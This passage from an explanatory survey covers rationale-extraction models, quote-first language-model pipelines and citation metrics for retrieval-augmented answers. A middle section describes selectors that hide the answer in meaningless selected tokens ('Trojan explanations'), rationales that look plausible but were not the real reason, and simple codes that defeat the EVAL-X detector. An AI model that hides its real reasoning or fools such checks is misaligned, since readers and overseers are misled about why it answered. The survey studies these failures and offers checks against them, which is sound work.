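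Jain and colleagues also used people in place of the predictor. For 100 texts from each of two datasets, three people read each snippet, chose a label and rated the snippet's readability from 1 to 5. Accuracy here refers to the majority vote.

| Snippet | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
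| FRESH, unbroken stretch | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, individual words | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |
| Random unbroken stretch | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |

People found unbroken stretches of text easier to read, especially on MultiRC. But a random stretch did almost as well as the one FRESH chose. With 100 texts per dataset, differences of 0.08 and 0.04 could partly be noise. The study is better evidence that the snippets are readable than that FRESH picks the right ones.

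Whole sentences can also serve as readable rationales. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, split each document into sentences and had BERT answer from each one separately. Training weights the error on each sentence by the model's relative confidence in its answer, so the model learns to be confident about the sentences that help. The final answer uses only the sentence that gave the most confident answer. Ordinary gradients are enough for training because it considers every sentence instead of sampling a selection.

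On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a Wikipedia article, this single-sentence model reached 90.1% accuracy, against 90.2% for BERT with the full text. On Movies it reached 60.6%, against BERT's 90.1%, because a review often contains both praise and criticism, and one sentence can't show which outweighs the other. Annotators marked at least two sentences as evidence for every MultiRC question, yet the model reached 66.8% using one, close to BERT's 67.7%. The model based its answer on the selected sentence alone, but that sentence can't have contained all the evidence a person would need. BERT may also have been relying on shortcuts, which the single-sentence model makes easier to see.

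### What the guarantee covers

In these designs, the predictor receives only the words that the selector picks. If the selector picks the same snippet from two texts, the predictor must give the same answer to both.

The selector, however, reads every word, so an unselected word can affect which words it chooses and, through them, the answer. In the extreme case, the selector works out the label itself and picks a word that signals it to the predictor. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why the selector chose a snippet or how the predictor used it. In tasks with a separate question, such as MultiRC, the predictor also reads the whole question, so the guarantee that it sees only selected text applies just to the passage.

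The guarantee also requires the predictor to receive only the plain text of the selected words. The selector's internal representations of those words would also carry information about the words it dropped, much as in CASE.

CLARITY, the model described in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), selects spans, converts them into scores for learned concepts and predicts the label from those scores. Information from outside the spans can still affect the prediction. The concept stage receives BERT's representations of the selected words, which can carry information from the rest of the text, and an optional connection takes information from the encoder straight to the final classifier. With BERT as its base, CLARITY's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary BERT on four datasets, but because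 of this leak, that is weak evidence that the selected words were enough. In the best configuration, predictions from the spans alone matched those from the full text 92% of the time, whereas they would always match with a strict bottleneck and a fixed selection.

### Erasure tests on a bottleneck

Suppose Dana's text has one more sentence: "Her receipt shows $0 for delivery." The selector chooses the same 14 words as before, and the predictor answers "no". With invented numbers, erasure tests might give these results:

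| Change to the text | What the selector does | Confidence in "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chooses the 14 words | 0.84 |
| Delete everything except the span | Keeps its choice | 0.84 |
| Delete the span | Runs again and chooses the receipt | 0.82 |
| Change "three shirts" to "two shirts" | Keeps its choice | 0.10 |
| Change "Dana" to "Maria" | Keeps its choice | 0.84 |

The second row gives a sufficiency of exactly 0 because the predictor, by design, reads the same words in both cases. The score therefore doesn't measure whether those words are good evidence. If the selector ran again on the span alone, it might choose a shorter piece, and the score could then differ from 0.

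Deleting the span and rerunning the whole model lowers confidence by only 0.02. This small drop shows that the text contained other evidence and that the selector could find it. The first answer still can't have come from the receipt, because the predictor wasn't given it in that run. For an ordinary classifier, the same drop would suggest that the span hardly mattered.

Real data can also contain redundant evidence. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a FEVER claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. The article states that she married four times, and the next sentence describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended. Either sentence supports the claim on its own, so deleting one still leaves evidence for it. Glockner and colleagues therefore evaluate whether the selected evidence is sufficient and don't require it to be comprehensive.

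Changing the number of shirts tests whether the predictor used the span, which the design doesn't guarantee. Here confidence in "no" falls to 0.10, so the predictor did use it. Changing Dana's name can't affect the answer while the selection stays fixed, because her name isn't in the span. If the selector runs again after the name changes and the answer changes, the name has affected the answer by changing which words were selected.

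*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) reports FRESH's ERASER scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness on five datasets. Sufficiency was 0.000 on all of them, as the design requires. Comprehensiveness was 0.219 on SST and only 0.037 on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions. The CoS-E figure is hard to interpret because the predictor answered only 24.8% of the questions correctly, and its confidence may have been too low to fall much when the rationale was removed.

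### Keeping the full text and training on the scores

UNIREX gives up the bottleneck to avoid such losses. Its main model reads the full text, while an extractor gives each word an importance score. Training combines four aims:

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

The first term rewards correct answers. The next two push the model to lose confidence when the extractor's top words are missing and to keep it when only those words remain. The last rewards agreement with the words people marked. The table compares the version of UNIREX that has a separate extractor with FRESH and with an ordinary model explained afterwards by a gradient-based method.

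| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, ordinary model | 93.8% | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| SST, FRESH | 78.8% | 0.219 | 0.000 |
| SST, UNIREX | 93.8% | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| CoS-E, ordinary model | 63.6% | 0.216 | 0.378 |
| CoS-E, FRESH | 24.8% | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E, UNIREX | 62.5% | 0.293 | 0.321 |

UNIREX keeps nearly all the accuracy and improves both scores over the ordinary model. FRESH's disadvantage may come partly from the test conditions. Chan and colleagues average results over ERASER's five cut-offs, the smallest of which keeps less than a word of an SST sentence. Unlike plain FRESH, this version of UNIREX was also trained on the words people had marked.

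However, UNIREX's main model still receives the unselected words, and its sufficiency of 0.321 on CoS-E means that the top words alone often fail to reproduce its confidence. Training on the two scores also makes them less reliable evidence, as Hsia and colleagues showed with their wrapper. FRESH's guarantee is narrower, but it doesn't depend on how the model behaves on damaged inputs.

### Quoting first, then answering

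A large language model can act as both selector and predictor without special training. The model is first prompted to copy out the passages relevant to a question, then prompted again to answer it. The quotes form a bottleneck if the second prompt contains only them and the question, because the rest of the text can then affect the answer only through the choice of quotes. If the second prompt also includes the full text, the model can use passages it didn't quote.

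Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested a version of this approach aimed more at accuracy than explanation. The model recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, shorter prompt that contains the recitation and the question but not the original text. Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly from inputs padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Reciting first and answering from the short prompt improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks. Hiding most of a long input can therefore improve the model's answers as well as make them easier for the reader to check. Both models are old, so newer ones may gain less.

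In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the model can see the whole text when it answers. It receives the text as numbered lines and returns the numbers of the lines it relied on, followed by its answer. In one example, the question is which character can't eat brandade, a dish that contains fish. The correct response is "Stuart", with a reference to line 1,284, where he mentions that he has been vegan for years. A response earns full credit only if both the answer and the lines are right. On synthetic texts of 10,000 characters, where each question required two facts, every leading model tested got both right in at least 98 of 100 trials.

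That is strong evidence that the models can find the right lines, but it doesn't establish that the answer came from them. The model could have worked out the answer from the full text and then listed the lines that fit. To test this, an experimenter would have to alter line 1,284 and run the model again. If the model received only the question and the quotes, without the full text, the same answer could come only from those or from what it learned in training.

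A language model can also misquote, because it writes its quotes word by word, whereas Lei and colleagues' selector can only keep or drop words. A model asked to quote Dana's question might write "Dana's $54 order ships free", which isn't in the question and already contains the answer. So a program should check that every quote appears in the source before the second prompt. The extraction prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for questions about research papers, includes instructions not to change any wording and to return an empty list when a document contains nothing relevant.

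A quote can be exact without supporting the claim beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical claims that models had backed with quotes. After a check removed any inexact quotes, another language model judged whether the rest supported their claims.

| Model | Claims judged | Supported, strict standard | Supported, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 207 | 36.2% | 87.4% |
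| GPT-5 mini | 563 | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 418 | 62.4% | 99.5% |

Longer claims were often harder to support. For GPT-5.4 mini, the strict rate fell from 77.2% for claims under 25 words to 51.5% for those of 35 words or more. The gap between the two standards suggests that most quotes were relevant but that many did not cover the whole claim.

The second stage also can't recover anything the first leaves out, because it doesn't see the original text. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a model first extracts the information in a problem and then reasons from the extract. The model occasionally dropped an instruction, such as to give the answer as a percentage, and the final answer came out as 0.05 instead of 5%. The extract does make such omissions easy to find. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, struggled to write usable extracts and needed a larger model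 to write them.

In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one model writes a summary of what a student seems to know, and a second predicts the student's answers to new questions from that summary alone. Accuracy was typically within 2% of predicting directly from the student's past answers, and the gap shrank as the summary's length limit rose. Using the stronger model to write the summary gave accuracies 5–10% higher than using it to make the predictions, which also suggests that the first stage is the harder one. Because the summaries are free text, a reader can't check them word for word against the source, as they could with a span.

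Even a strict bottleneck leaves the answering model with everything it learned in training. In the brandade example, line 1,284 doesn't mention fish, so the model has to supply the fact that brandade contains it. The model might also answer Dana's question from its training alone. A simple control is to run the second stage with the question and no quotes. Glockner and colleagues include an empty option among their candidate sentences because a model can solve some examples without the document. If the model answers "no" just as confidently without any quotes, there is little reason to think it needed them.

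## When the choice of span itself encodes the answer

Because the selector reads the whole text, it can predict the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words, even if those words have nothing to do with the question. In that case the predictor still sees only the selected words, but it uses them as a code for the answer, and they will mislead a reader who takes them for evidence.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a beer review that begins "murky , semi-opaque honey . low head". The label for the beer's appearance and the model's answer are both positive, but the selected rationale is a single full stop. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the rationale for a negative aroma rating is a hyphen, although the review complains of stale cereal grains.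 Both papers describe their example as cherry-picked, so the examples don't show how often this failure happens.

### How a meaningless word comes to predict the label

A full stop in the selected text can be a strong clue to a review's rating, even though nearly every review contains one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews each contain a full stop and a comma, and that the selector keeps one token from each review. If it keeps the full stop from every positive review and the comma from every negative one, the selected token reveals the rating.

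1. Before any selection, the full stop is uninformative. All 200 reviews contain one, and half of them are positive.
2. The selector starts with random settings. By chance, it picks the full stop from 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, and the comma from the rest. A selected full stop now means "positive" 60% of the time.
3. The predictor trains on these selections and learns to lean towards "positive" when it receives a full stop.
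4. Training rewards the selector when the predictor is right, so the selector picks the full stop from more of the positive reviews and fewer of the negative ones. The split may move to 80 and 20, then to 100 and 0, where the code is perfect.

Write *T* for the meaningless pattern, *Y* for the label and *g* for the selector. In the original data, the pattern and the label are independent:

P(Y | T) = P(Y)

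But the predictor learns from text that the selector has filtered, so it estimates P(Y | T, g), which can differ from P(Y). The selector can create this difference because it reads the whole review, including the real evidence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work treated the two probabilities as the same.

In some settings, a code is even the best solution to the training problem. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for joint training with a penalty on the number of selected features. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per input. For Dana's question, the selector could pick "Orders" to signal "no" and "over" to signal "yes". In the paper's demonstration, a jointly trained system classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from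 one pixel per image, because the choice of pixel revealed the digit.

Liu and colleagues also tested how readily a predictor learns from meaningless patterns. They removed accuracy from the selector's training goal, so that it kept an arbitrary 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same snippets, where guessing would give 50%. The snippets therefore seem to have contained little sentiment, and the first predictor had learned something else. Its accuracy did not carry over to new reviews.

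This experiment tests only the predictor's part in the failure, since the selector had no incentive to encode the answer in its choice of span. The 58% may understate how much sentiment the snippets contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments.

### Degeneration and the unselected words

Yu, Chang and colleagues had already described the problem in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) and named it degeneration. In their toy example, the selector keeps the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The selection is short and predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label.

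They reasoned that a selector that encodes the label in its choice of words leaves the real evidence unselected. They therefore added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is penalized unless the complement predictor does worse than the main predictor by a set margin, which pushes it to include all the useful evidence.

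They also tried giving the selector a label predicted by a classifier that had read the full text. The first two columns below show results for beer reviews covering several aspects, with 10% of the words selected. The last column shows results for a separate set of shorter passages about appearance alone.

| Design | Accuracy | Selected words that people had marked | Accuracy from unselected words |
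|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 82.1% | 86.1% | 74.6% |
| The same, with complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| Selector receives predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% | 85.8% |
| The same, with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 73.6% |

Giving the selector the label raised accuracy by 5 points and lowered agreement with people by almost 18 points, as expected if the selector was passing the label on. Adding the complement predictor restored most of the agreement with little loss of accuracy. Predictions from the unselected words were still over 73% accurate, so much of the evidence remained outside the rationale. People who saw only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time with Lei and colleagues' design and 58.0% with the design in the last row.

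### Faithful in letter, misleading to readers

Researchers commonly call a selected span faithful if the predictor provably received nothing else. A full stop selected only to signal the answer passes that test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that the test is incomplete because readers also make assumptions about how the system uses the span. They may assume that the system summarized the text before making a decision, or that it made a decision and then selected evidence to support it. Training the selector jointly with the predictor doesn't guarantee that either assumption is true.

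They distinguish two kinds of failure. In a "Trojan explanation", the span carries the answer in a form that readers won't notice, such as the position of the words or the number of commas. With a "dominant selector", the words look like ordinary evidence but weren't the selector's reason. Their invented example is a film review:

> Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short.

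Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and chooses the label "negative" for that reason. It has also trained on rationales written by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it selects "disappointed" as the span instead. To the reader, the error looks like an innocent misreading of one word. Training the selector to choose more plausible spans would make this failure harder to spot.

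Jacovi and Goldberg looked for Trojan explanations in real systems by training a classifier to predict each system's answer from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54.2% for FRESH. On news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25%, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%.

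These results show that the positions contain information about the answer but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, not that the predictor used it. The information could also come from how people write reviews, for example if satisfied reviewers tend to put their praise at the end.

### Why the remedies fall short

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct a system that defeats the complement predictor. An ordinary classifier reads the full text and chooses the label. The selector then keeps the first word for "positive" and the first two for "negative", and the predictor learns to infer the label from the number of words. The system is as accurate as the ordinary classifier and no easier to understand. To get past the complement predictor, the selector can also select all the real evidence, which makes the rationale look more reasonable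 even though the predictor still uses only the opening words.

In a subtler version, the selector keeps the three most positive words if the classifier has predicted "positive", and the three most negative if it has predicted "negative". A reader would probably find these rationales convincing, although the classifier may have based its prediction on something else.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the rationale can't explain the answer unless people also understand the selector. They tested how predictable two selectors were by replacing single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story". Even when the answer stayed the same, the selection changed in 22.6% of cases for Lei and colleagues' design and 33.5% for Bastings and colleagues'. In Bastings and colleagues' design, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate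 students with machine-learning experience then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40. A code for the answer could easily go unnoticed among such changes, though the changes don't prove that one exists.

Training the selector and predictor separately, as FRESH does, removes the fourth step of the process above because the selector gets no feedback from the predictor. The third step remains possible because FRESH's predictor still trains on selections made with the help of a model trained on the task, and it can learn any accidental pattern in them.

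FR, a 2022 method, instead makes the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into internal representations. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, explain that sharing should make both attend to similar features of the text, which leaves less room for a private code between them.

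Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a second selector that tries to fool the predictor. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker learns to pick words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong label.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to give each label equal probability when it receives the attacker's words.

If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review, and the predictor then learns to ignore full stops. Real praise is harder to find in a negative review, though some reviews contain both praise and criticism. Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor should still end up with at least 75% confidence in the positive label when shown a genuine positive phrase, provided such phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

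The table shows the overlap between the selected words and the words people marked, as an F1 score out of 100. Each selector keeps about 10% of the text.

| Design | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| The same, with attacker | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
| Shared encoder | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| Shared encoder, with attacker | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |

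Adding the attacker improves the results in every column, while sharing an encoder improves them less. The text experiments used a single random seed, although the gains were consistent across datasets. With BERT as the underlying network, the shared encoder scored only 26.4 on appearance, or 33.6 with the attacker, so a more powerful network alone did not select better words.

Agreement with people measures plausibility, so the attacker's success rate is more direct evidence about codes. The attacker fooled the predictor very often under the ordinary design, but only about half the time after the correction, which is no better than chance. This shows that the predictor resists the kind of attack it trained against. The method should also stop the first-word code, since the attacker can pick the first word of a negative review. The method protects less against the three-word version, because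 those words are really connected to sentiment and the predictor should use them.

Another option is to remove the bottleneck and let the predictor read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the predictor first answer from the full text. A selector then looks for a span that leads the same predictor to the same answer, and the system checks that it does. Brinner and Zarrieß train a single model to answer from the full text and score each word's importance, but never train it to answer from the selected words alone. A selector can't determine the answer in either design. As with UNIREX, the drawback is that the unselected words can affect the answer.

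### EVAL-X and the codes that pass it

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect codes with an independent evaluator. They train the evaluator to predict the label from randomly masked inputs, keeping each feature with probability 0.5 regardless of what the input contains:

maximize E[log q(y | x_r)], where x_r is what remains of the input *x* after random masking

An evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs can't learn a code for the label from the masks, because random masks don't contain one. It also gets used to incomplete inputs. The test compares its accuracy on the selector's spans with that of the original predictor.

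On the handwritten digits, the one-pixel system's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Jethani and colleagues also used the same principle to build REAL-X, whose predictor trains only on random masks. Its selector therefore has to choose features that are informative without a code. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. When two radiologists ranked the selections of four systems on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best system had 2.29.

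Hsia and colleagues defeated EVAL-X with two simple codes. Both start with the label a model predicts from a full film review, and neither uses any information about how the model reached that label.

The first code looks up how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews, then outputs the words in the current review that are most typical of the predicted label. The original model's accuracy was 92.5%, and Hsia and colleagues count a code as detected if the evaluator's accuracy is more than 10% lower. The code is detected when it outputs one word (61.5%) or five (77.6%), but not when it outputs ten (83.7%) or 100 (92.4%).

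The second code queries the evaluator and outputs any single word that makes the evaluator give the desired label. This matches the original model's accuracy exactly. Someone without access to the evaluator can train several imitations of it and combine their votes, though this needed about 50 words to pass on accuracy.

EVAL-X is therefore good at detecting arbitrary signals such as pixel positions, but it can't detect a code made of words that themselves predict the label. The evaluator tests whether the span is good evidence for the answer, and a selector can reach the answer in another way and then pick good evidence for it.

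*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) reports that when a large language model chose its own evidence, its explanations also encoded the answer. The paper uses conditional dependence to define encoding formally as predictive power beyond what the values in an explanation appear to provide.

### Checks a reader can run

No single check catches every code, but several are cheap enough to run together.

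- Show the span to someone who hasn't read the text and ask for the answer. A full stop fails at once. The person should also see random spans of the same length, as a control.
- Give the span to a fresh model that has trained on complete or randomly masked texts. It must not train on this selector's output, because it could then learn the same code.
- Give the full text to the system's own predictor. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared five trained versions of a model for hotel reviews and found that predictors that did better on full reviews came with rationales closer to those people had marked. Some predictors were accurate on the selected spans but failed on the full text, which is a warning sign, though unfamiliarity with longer inputs could contribute.
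- Find the selected words in a text with the opposite answer and give them to the predictor. If a full stop from a negative review also produces "positive", the predictor is reading a code.
- Change something outside the span, rerun both the selector and the predictor, and see whether the answer changes.

The last check is the most useful when the span looks convincing. In the film example, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the answer from negative to positive, although "Iran" was never in the rationale. The same check works on Dana's question if the selector picks "Orders" to signal "no" and "over" to signal "yes". Changing three shirts to two makes the selector switch words, and the answer becomes "yes". If the experimenter makes the same change but keeps "Orders" selected, the answer stays "no" because the predictor doesn't receive the number of shirts, so the selector must have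 computed the answer.

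## Building answers on retrieved evidence

Dana's question includes the delivery rule, so a selector only has to pick it out. Real customers rarely include it. If someone asks "Do I pay for shipping on three $18 shirts?", the model must either look the rule up or rely on its parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) takes the first approach by fetching documents for the question and giving them to the model before it answers. The answer can then cite those documents, which the reader can open.

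### From question to cited answer

A shop's chatbot with a basic RAG system would work in six steps.

1. Split: a program cuts the shop's help pages into short passages. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used passages of 100 words, partly because people can check them easily.
2. Index: an encoder, a small neural network, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Some systems index the words themselves instead.
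3. Retrieve: the system encodes the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. "Do I pay for shipping?" can then match "Orders over $50 go out free", although the two have no words in common.
4. Read: the system puts the best few passages into the model's prompt, each with a number, along with the question.
5. Write: the model composes the answer.
6. Cite: the model or another program links each sentence to one or more passages.

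Many systems merge the last two steps, so the model generates the passage number after a sentence the same way it generates any other word. The number is therefore a prediction, and it takes a separate test to find out whether the model used that passage.

Citations also can't make up for poor retrieval. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the five top-ranked passages contained only 56.8% of the answers Gao and colleagues were looking for. A model given only those passages must omit the missing answers or supply them from what it learned in training, without a passage to cite.

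Current search assistants may repeat the retrieval step several times. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it issued about three queries per prompt and received 43 links on average, but cited only about four. Across the platforms, later queries became more specific, adding dates, places and names.

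### Four ways to attach a source

Designs differ in when they choose the source and in how closely they tie the text to it.

| Design | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | The cited passage is one that the system retrieved | The passage doesn't support the sentence |
| Citing after writing | The cited passage exists | The same, and the model may have written the sentence without seeing the passage |
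| Choosing spans first | Each sentence has source spans that the system chose before writing it | The sentence goes beyond its spans |
| Quoting by pointer | The quoted words are in the source | The quote is irrelevant or covers only part of the claim |

To cite sources while writing, a model needs only an instruction in the prompt and perhaps a few examples. The guarantee in the first row depends on a program that rejects any cited number or link that retrieval didn't return. Amani and colleagues found that without such a program, at most about 5% of cited links came from outside the search results, and only 1–2% of citations were invented.

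To test citing after writing, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used a retriever to find the best-matching passage for each sentence. On ASQA, these answers contained nearly as many correct facts as answers written with the passages in view (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citations fully supported only 26.7% of sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model could see the passages. The sentences were often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, so the retriever had little to match. That version of ChatGPT is obsolete, but any model that writes without sources could have the same problem. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design because the search for a source starts only after the answer is written.

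A system can also check its citations before it replies. In *VeriCite* (2025), the model drafts an answer with citations, judges whether each passage helps answer the question, and then writes a final answer from the cited statements and their references.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order. Their system first copies relevant spans from the documents and discards any that it can't find there word for word. It then groups the spans into clusters, one for each planned sentence, and writes the sentences in turn. If C_i is the cluster for sentence s_i, the model chooses each sentence to maximize:

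p(s_i | s_1, …, s_(i−1), C_i)

For the shop, one cluster might contain "Orders over $50 ship free" and "to mainland addresses", and the next might contain a span about delivery times. Each sentence's cluster serves as its citation, so citing takes no extra step.

People compared a version of this system, which plans and writes in a single pass, with one that cites whole documents while writing. Both used Google's Gemini model.

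| Task | Design | Sentences with full support | Time to check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Spans first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarizing several articles | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarizing several articles | Spans first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

The shorter citations made checking much faster. In answers to questions, the citations for each sentence averaged 48 tokens, compared with 2,153 for whole documents. The shorter citations supported summaries less well, perhaps because a whole article is more likely than a few phrases to contain everything a sentence says.

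The prompted system shows the model each span highlighted inside its document, so the model can also use the surrounding text. This makes the spans less of a bottleneck than the formula above suggests. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or in the next one.

In a looser variant, the model commits to whole documents. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list the documents it will rely on before it reasons, and to cite only those. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training raised the share of responses that a judge model rated consistent and grounded from 58.5% to 83.9% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. The same judge supplied part of the training reward, so the second figure may be inflated. The model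 still reads every retrieved document, so the list limits only what it may cite.

### Quotations that a model cannot invent

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) arranges answers on a spectrum from a list of source snippets, through quotation and paraphrase, to free text. Its quoting system prompted a model ten times per question to answer in word-for-word quotes and kept the answer with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were inside quotes. The unquoted words could still change the meaning, for example by joining two quotes with "because".

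A system can prevent misquotation by having the model give only a location, such as "document 2, characters 140 to 188", and having a program copy the words from there. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) note in *Cited but Not Verified* that Anthropic's Citations API returns character-level positions in the source documents. *ACL-Verbatim* also guarantees exact quotation, using a small classifier that marks words in retrieved research papers.

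Constrained decoding is another way to guarantee exact quotes. While the model writes a quote, a program allows only tokens that continue a passage in the chosen document. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares this with asking the model for exact quotes and with replacing each attempted quote with the most similar text in the cited document. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for the overlap between the reference evidence and the quotes produced by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three sets of questions.

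| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for exact quotes | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Constrained decoding | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Replacing with the nearest match | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |

Both corrections helped a great deal, but on the two harder sets the quotes still mostly missed the reference evidence. With Gemma-3-12B, constrained decoding lowered the BioASQ score from 28.8 to 20.8. Document position also had too much influence, with 81.8% of the BioASQ citations pointing to the first two of five documents. *ACL-Verbatim* reports similar difficulty, with a best word-level F1 of 53.6 for its classifier and 48.7 for the strongest language model it tested. These scores can penalize a good quote that the reference evidence does not include, but they are low enough that many of the chosen spans could still be wrong.

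An exact quote can also mislead by leaving something out. If a shop's rule is "Orders over $50 ship free to mainland addresses", quoting only "ship free to mainland addresses" would lead customers with smaller orders to expect free shipping.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues defined the two best-known measures of citation support in their benchmark, ALCE. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

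Write *s* for a sentence and *C* for the set of passages it cites. Let φ(passages, s) be 1 if the passages together entail the sentence, meaning that anyone who accepts them must accept it too, and 0 otherwise. Then:

- recall(s) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise;
- a citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C \ c, s) = 1, so that it can't support the sentence alone and the others don't need it;
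- precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

ALCE averages recall over the sentences of an answer and precision over its citations. Suppose the shop's chatbot has retrieved four passages:

- A: "Orders over $50 ship free to mainland addresses."
- B: "Mainland orders arrive within three working days."
- C: "We have sold shirts since 1998."
- D: "Island deliveries cost $12."

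| Sentence in the answer | Cites | Recall | Citations with precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland orders over $50 ship free and arrive within three working days. | A, B, C | 1 | A, B |
| Island deliveries cost $12. | D | 1 | D |
| Returns are free. | A | 0 | none |
| The shop opens on Sundays. | none | 0 | none |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations are precise, so precision is 60%. In the first sentence, A can't support the whole claim alone, but B and C can't support it without A, so A counts as precise. C is irrelevant because A and B are enough. The last sentence scores 0 for recall even if the shop does open on Sundays.

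ALCE computes φ with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model trained on pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other. TRUE agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. It does worse on precision partly because it can't recognize partial support. If a fifth passage, E, stated the whole first sentence and the answer cited B and E, the formula would mark B as irrelevant, even though B confirms the delivery time.

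Choosing answers by the judge's score makes that score less reliable, as with the erasure scores. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each ASQA question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the sample that people also checked, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. A system can also score almost perfectly on both measures by returning the top passage as its answer and citing it, so ALCE measures correctness and fluency too.

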